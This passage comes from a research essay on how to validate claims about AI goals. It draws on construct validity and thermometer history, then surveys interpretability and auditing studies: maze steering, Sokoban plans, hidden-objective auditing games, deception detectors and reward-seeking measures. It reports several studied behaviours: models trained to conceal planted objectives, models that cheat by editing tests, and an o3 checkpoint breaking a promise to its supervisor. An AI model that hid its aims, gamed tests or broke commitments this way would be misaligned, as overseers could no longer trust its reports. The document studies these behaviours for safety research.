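The numbers in this example are invented. G has a prior probability of 0.5 and M has one of 0.8, and the two are independent. If both are true, the chance that steering has no effect is 0.1. If either is false, that chance is 0.8 rather than 1, because a large change to the activations can turn the agent by accident.

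The chance that both claims are true is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The overall chance of no effect is then

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

The 0.52 probability of a null result includes 0.04 from cases where G and M are both true (0.4 × 0.1) and 0.08 from cases where G is true but M is false (0.1 × 0.8). After a null result, the probability of G is therefore 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23. The same calculation for M gives 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. The table compares these results with those for a mapping that starts with a probability of 0.3.

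| M at the start | G after no effect | M after no effect | G if steering works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

A failed prediction counts more heavily against the goal claim when the mapping is well supported. With a poorly supported mapping (M at 0.3), a failure lowers G only from 0.5 to 0.42, because the mapping is more likely to be at fault. A mapping without independent support therefore makes the goal claim harder to refute. A success would raise G by 0.17, about twice as much as a failure lowers it. These changes balance on average because failures are more than twice as likely as successes here, but a team that reports its successes and blames its failures on the probe will seem to be making steady progress.

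Repeating the experiment doesn't help much. Suppose the team tries the same mapping in many mazes, with the same chances each time, and steering never works. The failures can rule out only the possibility that G and M are both true. The other possibilities started with a total probability of 0.85, including 0.35 for G without M, so the probability of G never falls below 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. If the probability of M had started at 0.8, the probability of G could have fallen to about 0.17.

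Evidence about the mapping alone helps even when it arrives after the experiment. A separate check that would have raised M from 0.3 to 0.8 beforehand lowers G from 0.42 to 0.23 if it is done afterwards, without another steering run. Researchers who can't interpret a failure should therefore spend their time checking the mapping.

Assuming that G and M are independent is a simplification. The same destinations suggested the goals and supplied the probe's labels, so a mistake about either G or M could easily cause a mistake about the other.

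### What psychologists ask of a test

Psychologists have long had to find support for such mappings, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a "construct". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct.

They give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is none.) The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The two interpretations lead to different expectations about what else the scores will correlate with. If they also correlate with fraternity brothers'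 ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes a more plausible interpretation than ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws in which a construct occurs its nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs to each other, and others connect constructs to observations, so the network includes both the theory of anxiety and the link between anxiety and a test score. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment didn't properly check either. Researchers should give up their interpretation of the test if varied evidence already supports the theory, and change the theory if the test has the better record. The calculation with G and M follows the same pattern.

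A measure can match its labels closely and still measure the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an item on an intelligence test would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because it would probably measure age. In the maze, an agent pursuing the cheese should sometimes fail to reach it, perhaps because it misjudges a wall. If g predicts the agent's destination perfectly even in those runs, it may be tracking where the agent will end up rather than what the agent is pursuing.

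The philosopher Denny Borsboom defines validity more simply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. On his definition, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A fuel gauge is valid because the fuel level moves the needle, even though moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the fuel level. By the same standard, g could be a valid measure of the agent's goal even if steering along w did nothing. A null result from steering counts against the mapping only if the mapping includes the claim that g controls the moves, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether they are claiming that or only that g reliably indicates the goal.

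Psychology offers useful standards for validating measures, but psychologists often don't meet them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova makes the related criticism that psychologists studying happiness often rely on what respondents ordinarily take happiness to be instead of developing a theory of it. Researchers studying AI goals run the same risk if they borrow "goal" from everyday speech and never say what else should be true of a system that has one.

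### Agreement between methods, separation between traits

One way to support a mapping is to measure the same thing by a different method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. (This is the psychologist Donald Campbell, not the physicist Norman Campbell.) Convergent validity requires that different measures of one trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that they agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when the measures of different traits share a method. The traits should also be related to one another in roughly the same way under every method.

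Many measures fail even these demands. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on traits such as courtesy and honesty, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but the honesty ratings correlated only 0.12 with the honesty score from the word test. Ratings of poise correlated slightly more with that score, at 0.16. The 0.74 probably had more to do with how children rate their classmates than with a link between courtesy and honesty, but someone who had seen only that number might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

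Probes can have the same fault. If one language model writes all the example texts for both a flattery probe and a dishonesty probe, the probes may pick up that model's style and agree for reasons unrelated to either trait. Two probes trained on the same labels in neighbouring layers also don't count as two methods. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar measures reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones.

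In the maze case, testing g against rival readings matters at least as much as showing that it agrees with independent signs of pursuit. On one rival reading, g measures how close the cheese is to the starting square. The researchers could measure that distance directly and vary it independently of where the agent goes. If g tracks the distance more closely than it tracks any independent sign of pursuit, the mapping is doubtful, even if g predicted destinations well in the original mazes.

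### How thermometers came to overrule touch

Two methods can disagree before anyone knows which to trust. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book of that name by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how physicists dealt with this problem. To measure a hidden quantity X, they observe another quantity Y and rely on a law, X = f(Y). To check the law, they would need values of X from another source, and at first they have none. In the maze, X is what the agent pursues and Y is g.

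This difficulty arose with thermometers. Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers fixed those points, but when a mercury thermometer shows 50, an alcohol thermometer shows 44 and a water thermometer shows 26. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc compared them by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50, and mercury came closest to the calculated values. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton later disputed. If that assumption was wrong, a liquid that failed De Luc's test could have been accurate.

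In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a test that avoided such assumptions. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass showed 354 and one made of a particular crystal showed 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. The test assumes little more than that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang presents it as a partial answer to Duhem, because when a type of thermometer fails, few assumptions could be at fault. But the test may not single out one type, since several might pass and still disagree with one another, or none might pass.

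The maze researchers could copy Regnault with little effort by training one probe on half of their runs and another on the other half, then applying both to new runs. If the probes often give opposite signs for the same run, at least one is wrong, whatever the agent's goal is, provided that it pursues only one goal at a time. Agreement between the probes would be weaker evidence, because both could be measuring the distance to the cheese.

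Chang calls the longer history of temperature measurement epistemic iteration. People began with the feeling that some things are hotter than others, and they accepted the first instruments because these roughly matched that feeling. Later they used the instruments to correct it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes Chang's view, each stage builds on the earlier concept of temperature while revising it, and better measurements allow better tests of theory, which lead to better instruments. The process is circular, but physicists could tell whether it was working because their measurements and theories fitted together increasingly well.

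Cronbach and Meehl also use the thermometer as an example, and they explain why people came to trust it over touch. Different observers got the same reading. The melting point of a given material varied little on the new scale, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the temperature reading. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. If an instrument's readings had conflicted with touch and improved nothing else, there would have been no reason to use them to correct touch.

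This gives researchers a standard for when to trust g over its labels. If g was positive in a run that ended at the corner, they might say that the agent was after the cheese and got lost. They have a good case if runs like this one differ in other ways from ordinary trips to the corner, for example if the agent first walked into dead ends near the cheese. Without such evidence, they are using the mapping to explain away its own failure. Their argument would also be circular if they used a probe trained on destinations to show that the agent usually reaches what it pursues. Testing whether things expand when heated with a mercury thermometer is similarly circular, and physicists avoid the problem by checking the thermometer against one that works on a different principle.

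### When nobody is sure of the labels

A deception detector is also a mapping, from activations or outputs to the claim that a model is trying to mislead someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently have no good way to check a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Checking one requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and labelling them means saying what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Researchers therefore have to make a claim about the model's goal before they can run the test that was supposed to support it.

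They explain the difficulty by comparing language models with animals. We can often work out an animal's desires, beliefs or actions if we know the other two. We can reasonably guess that an animal's desires come from hunger and fear, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In a purely conversational setting, they also lack the best evidence against a liar, an action that contradicts the words, because the model only produces words.

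An example comes from MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that tempt models to lie. In one scenario, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents. After a reported breach, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were safe, and described its rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, because it seems to have read the prompt as an invitation to write fiction.

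Smith and colleagues looked for behaviour that would separate the two readings. When they told the model it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it nearly always dropped the MASK character. They then told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The same request now usually failed, and Gemini kept saying it was Qwen. If the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the request worked again. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

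That is a reasonable inference here, because Gemini had no obvious motive to lie about its name. It isn't safe in general, because a model determined to keep up a lie would also stay in character when told to stop. Smith and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that questioning is unreliable in just the cases that matter. Dropping the character is fairly good evidence of roleplay, but a model that keeps it may be either sincere or lying.

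Two ways of labelling the same answers can also disagree, which is a failure of convergence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks the assistant for a rodent-infested church whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do, but invents reassuring details, such as that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only whether the answer contradicts one chosen fact, that the staff are aware. A language model that read the whole conversation labelled the answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between the two methods overall and often sided with the language model. They add that the problem matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

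Wrong labels make a detector's score hard to interpret. If only 80% of the labels are right, a perfect detector would match 80% of them, and a detector that matched them all would be wrong a fifth of the time. When a detector doesn't flag an answer labelled deceptive, researchers can blame the detector or the label, much as the maze researchers can blame the mapping or the goal claim.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but incomplete. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes state an intention to deceive, which makes those examples easy to label. But a detector that works on them may be responding to the written statement, and could miss a model that deceives without writing one. Researchers could instead try to detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. They would then need no claim about its goals, but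 they would still need one about its beliefs. They could also train a chosen belief into a model, but they would have to check that the training worked, a difficulty that may also affect systems with planted goals.

One of the tests they suggest needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players of a game that rewards lying should each win about half the time. If one of them starts winning more often after getting the detector, the detector has probably picked up something about lies. Like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, this test avoids the most doubtful assumption. But Smith and colleagues point out that in a game such as Werewolf, where a few players have secret roles, the detector might only learn to recognise who has the role that calls for lying.

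### Deciding in advance what would count against what

Researchers can't eliminate Duhem's problem, but they can make it easier to tell which claim is at fault. Before steering, the maze team should fix the mapping and write down how much they will change the activations and whether g is supposed to control the moves or only indicate the goal. Recording rough probabilities for G and M and for a null result would also help, because these commit the team to how much a failure should lower its confidence in each claim.

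Using mazes that played no part in finding w and that separate the rival readings, the team can agree beforehand on how to read the likely results:

| Result in the new mazes | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|
| Probes trained on separate halves of the old runs often disagree about the same run | The mapping |
| The agent finds the cheese by sensible routes wherever it is, but the sign of g doesn't predict this | The mapping |
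| The agent ignores the cheese in nearly every maze | The goal claim |
| g predicts the destination, but making it negative changes nothing | The claim that g controls the moves |
| Random directions turn the agent towards the corner as often as w does | The steering test, because a success with w would mean little |

The second and third results come mostly from watching the agent, so the team can use them to test G without relying on M. The first result provides evidence about M and requires almost no assumptions about G. Doing these tests before the steering experiment makes a later null result much stronger evidence, as the calculation showed.

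Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, if the team revises either the test or the theory after a failure, it needs fresh data to test the revised version. A new cut-off of 0.2 may well be better than 0, but the team can't confirm that with the same mazes it used to choose 0.2. The same applies if the team keeps g and changes the goal from "the cheese" to "the yellow object". In both cases, the team has to make a new prediction and run the agent in new mazes.

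## Can these methods recover a goal that is already known?

If researchers already know a system's goal, they can blame the mapping with more confidence when a steering experiment fails. In the invented example, a null result lowered the probability that the mapping is right only from 0.8 to 0.69, because the goal claim was also in doubt. If the goal claim were certain, the chance that the mapping is right and steering has no effect would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that the mapping is wrong and steering has no effect would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A null result would then lower the probability that the mapping is right from 0.8 to 0.08/0.24, or about 0.33.

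Researchers therefore test their methods on systems whose goals they believe they already know from the instructions in a prompt, the reward used in training, or data chosen to train in a particular goal. They can be wrong about the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for reaching the cheese, but it ran to the empty corner.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

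They first tested the claim that the network pursues both the cheese and the corner, and that features of the maze determine which one it heads for. They took about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, and tried to predict the network's choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, each measured both in a straight line and in steps. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese", so the distances help but leave many choices unexplained. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks close. These results fit the claim about two goals, but they also fit an agent whose only goal is cheese and which often fails to detect it from far away, although that agent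 would need some other reason to head for the corner.

To find the mapping, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

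They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. They scored each edit by the average probability (geometric mean) of the moves on the direct path to the target. Editing one channel scored 0.647, and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

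These results are good evidence for a mapping from the channels to the cheese's location, but not to the network's pursuit of it. When the copied values came from a maze with the cheese far from the top right, the network ignored the marked place, just as it often ignores real cheese there. Something other than the channels determines whether the network goes to that place. The eleven channels are therefore closer to a belief than to a desire, which makes them unlike g.

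### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent makes plans when it has learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it.

Bush and colleagues decided beforehand what a plan would consist of. For each square of the board, the agent might represent whether it will later step onto that square and from which side, and whether it will push a box off the square and in which direction. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They trained a linear probe for each question on the 32 activations at the matching position in the network. The labels came from what the agent went on to do, much as the labels for g came from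 destinations. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, so they were probably not computing the answers themselves.

The next step was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, and repeated everything with random vectors of about the same size:

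| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The columns for random vectors show that random changes sent the agent down the long route in roughly three levels out of ten, though the rate varied widely from one set of random vectors to another. That is over half of the 56.2% success rate in the first row, so the 56.2% does not by itself show precise control over the box.

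Two other findings fit the idea that these are plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait. During training, the plans became readable at about the time the agent began to benefit from such pauses.

The study supports a mapping from activations to plans about as well as any study of this kind has, but it did not test a claim about goals. Bush and colleagues took the goal from the reward, and the agent still got the boxes onto the targets after they changed its route. To find the goal in the same way, they would have needed a state that, when altered, gave the agent the goal of putting the boxes somewhere else. The activations may contain no such state, because the aim of the game never changed during training and so may be built into the weights, where Chalmers places standing attitudes.

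### A goal from the prompt

Arghal and colleagues could vary the goal, because they told their language model which square of the grid to reach. Much of their evidence concerns whether the model pursued that square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key. So the model roughly pursued the square it was given, but it also tended somewhat to pick up keys, which the instruction doesn't explain.

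They also tried to read the model's plan by training a decoder to predict its first ten moves from the activations just before it moved. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, because one that predicted them one at a time could have extended a plausible path without using the activations. Random guessing gets the first five moves right with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The best decoder did so 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning. For the first move alone, accuracy was 41.5% before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Over the same interval, accuracy at decoding the map of the grid fell from 75% to 60%.

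This suggests that the model starts with a rough picture of the grid and a vague route, and ends up with a clearer next move. The mapping has less support than the one for Sokoban, because editing the activations that the map probes read did not change the model's moves. Representing the goal square's location is also weak evidence of a goal, since a model told to avoid that square would presumably have to represent its location too.

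### Four teams and a hidden objective

Unlike the people who ran these experiments, the investigators in an auditing game don't know what they are looking for. One group trains a hidden goal or habit into a language model, and other people try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to please reward models, the automatic judges that score a language model's answers during training, and they also trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

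The teams' methods included the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Another technique from the same work uses only text: the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

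Marks and colleagues had planted the objective, so they could tell which teams were right. The result is evidence that people using a mixture of tools can correctly describe an objective trained into a model. It is weaker evidence for any one mapping from features to goals, because a team that sees a suggestive feature will then question the model about it. The result also comes from only one model and four teams, and the exercise can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

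Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh on each run. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

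### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on more than one target. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned from chat transcripts that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. Each model then received either milder or stronger training against confessing.

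The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

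Tools that use activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents with the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts with the same training, and on models with the stronger training they did slightly worse than chat alone. The worst tool, a steering vector meant to make the target more honest, had an overall success rate of 22.3%. It often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

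AuditBench tests whether investigators can find a model's behaviours, and only some of these resemble goals. One model was trained to secretly seek users' attachment, and another to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. But others were trained to grow more excitable as a conversation goes on, or to invent citations when asked about AI safety. An investigator who correctly reports that a model invents citations has not attributed a goal to it. Even for the model trained to seek attachment, a correct guess only has to match the description its makers trained towards, so the scoring doesn't test whether the model has an aim or just a habit of writing warm messages.

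### Finding a goal and confirming one

In some of the AuditBench failures, the tool produced useful evidence but the agent still didn't find the planted behaviour. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder brought up features about the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

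The sparse autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about regulation and criticism of government suggested the hypothesis, which the agent then confirmed by asking the model about AI policy.

A habit like that one is easy to confirm, because anyone can ask about a new law and read the answer. Confirming a goal is harder, as the maze agent shows. A test that is good enough to confirm a suspected goal may also be useless for finding an unknown one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true goal always passes a test and 5% of wrong goals also pass. If researchers are choosing between two equally likely goals, a pass raises the probability of the one they tested from 50% to about 95%. If they test 1,000 equally likely candidates, about 50 wrong goals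 will pass along with the right one, and each goal that passes has a probability of about 2%.

The list of ten guesses has the same weakness. It is a reasonable way to measure whether an investigator is looking in the right area, but nobody could act on a report that named ten possible goals, nine of them wrong. The investigator would still need an experiment for which the ten guesses predict different results.

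### Telling a model who wants what

A model that writes good code may be trying to do what the user wants, or it may be trying to get a high score from the grader, the automatic process that marks its work in training. When the grader rewards what users want, both aims produce the same code, much as the cheese and the corner produced the same moves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two aims by changing what the model believes.

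They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions. If R is that rate, the measure is

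Δ = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the test failed because it changed the model's belief about only one party. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law prefers comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions. Any single preference could be carried over to another party in this way, so the shift was about the same whoever held the preference. Teaching the model that two parties have opposing preferences removes most of the ambiguity. More generally, one can test a claim about what a system desires only by knowing something about what it believes.

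The method was checked on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about two of the versions, but the one trained to please users came out slightly in favour of the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame that version, not the measure. They say that the original model already leaned towards the grader, and that in separate tests this version had learned its aim least well. The first reason depends on the measure itself, but the second doesn't, so blaming the version is a fair way to deal with Duhem's problem. They add that the version had moved towards users compared with the original model, as it should have. The case also shows that researchers may "know" a planted goal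 only in a weak sense, because they knew what they had trained the model to want, but it seems to have learned it only in part.

A better check used two models that Højmark and colleagues had no part in making. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

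The next experiment used checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Each checkpoint was given a task it could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference in log-odds between the two conditions is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

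The experiment needs a mapping from the documents to what the model comes to believe, though it uses no probe. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. They concede that if it showed nothing on a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the training had failed. They also acknowledge that a positive result doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and that the method ranks only the parties they thought to include, so some other aim could influence the model more than any of them. The method is a good way to confirm a suspicion about the grader, but researchers would have to form that suspicion some other way.

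### Are planted goals too easy to read?

The main objection to all tests with planted goals is that these goals may leave much plainer traces than goals that arise in ordinary training. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words.

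The difference was related to cakes, even though the text was not. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it respond to a request for a joke about a physicist with something like a baking manual. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 attempts per model. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces.

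They think the traces are a kind of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could predict them better by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models predicted the training documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer make much use of the traces, but some models also learned the false facts less well.

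A goal might be harder to read simply because training instilled it more weakly. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still varied greatly in how easy they were to read. A quirk was usually among the hardest to read when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards.

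Identifying the quirk was harder still in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. With an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, investigators identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. Mixing unrelated data into the training had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on one family of models, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Weaker learning may explain part of what Minder and colleagues saw, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

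So the objection is right about many existing tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Most of the best results of Szablewski and colleagues also required a copy of the model from before the planting, which researchers studying a new commercial model often don't have.

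Some of the evidence does involve goals that nobody planted. The maze network's goals and the Sokoban agent's plans arose in ordinary reinforcement learning, and editing activations redirected both. The late o3 checkpoint's interest in its grader wasn't planted either. But in each of these cases the researchers were confirming something they had already described, and the two agents are much smaller than a language model. Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny what they were doing, and the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. The o3 checkpoints, by contrast, reasoned openly about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts on tasks designed to reveal such an interest.

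If planted goals are usually easier to read from activations, failures on them are more informative than successes. A tool that can't find a preference for Italian food in a model with a billion weights is unlikely to find a subtler aim in a larger one. If it does find the preference, it may only have detected that the model was recently trained on text about food.

The maze researchers can avoid much of this problem because their agent is small enough to retrain from scratch. They could train one agent with the cheese in a different place every time, so that only the cheese predicts the reward. They could train another with the reward always in the corner and the cheese anywhere. They would then check in new mazes that each agent does what its training favoured, and have someone who doesn't know which agent is which apply the procedure to both. A good result would show that their way of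 finding directions tends to work, but each new agent would have its own direction, so they would still have to test g itself in the original agent.

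## Do a language model's choices, reports and activations agree about its values?

Researchers studying an ordinary language model's values have no known correct answers to check their findings against. Its developers know which answers they rewarded, but the training may have produced something else, as it did with the agent that ran to the empty corner. Researchers therefore have to check whether different kinds of evidence agree, as Campbell and Fiske asked of psychological tests. A language model provides more kinds of evidence than the maze agent because it can choose between described outcomes and answer questions about itself.

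Each kind of evidence needs a rule that connects it to values. For activations, the rule is a mapping like the one for g. For choices, it is roughly that a model values what it picks, and for reports, that what a model says about itself is true. The rules for choices and reports are assumptions too, though they may sound obvious, and each seems to fail in some experiments.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

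Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers can vary, they asked most questions ten times and in both orders.

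They then looked for numbers that would account for the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should pick x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose that less poverty has an average utility of 1.5, the kayak has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose less poverty about 84% of the time.

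The formula assumes noisy rationality, so a systematic fault can be misread as a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one set of preferences to a battery of economic tests, using the similar assumption that a model usually takes the better option and sometimes answers at random.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. Their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better, and their preferences were seldom circular (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of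 the time.

These results are strong evidence that the answers are not noise, but weaker evidence that a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. A person can consistently rank 500 films by length without caring how long a film is, and a language model could likewise be ranking events by how good most people would consider them.

The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. For N lives from country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

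U(N) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries share the same a, a rate of ten to one means that their values of b differ by a ln 10, or about 2.3a. Doubling that difference would give a rate of a hundred to one. A fairly small change in fitted utilities can therefore change the headline number a great deal.

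### When the model may decline to choose

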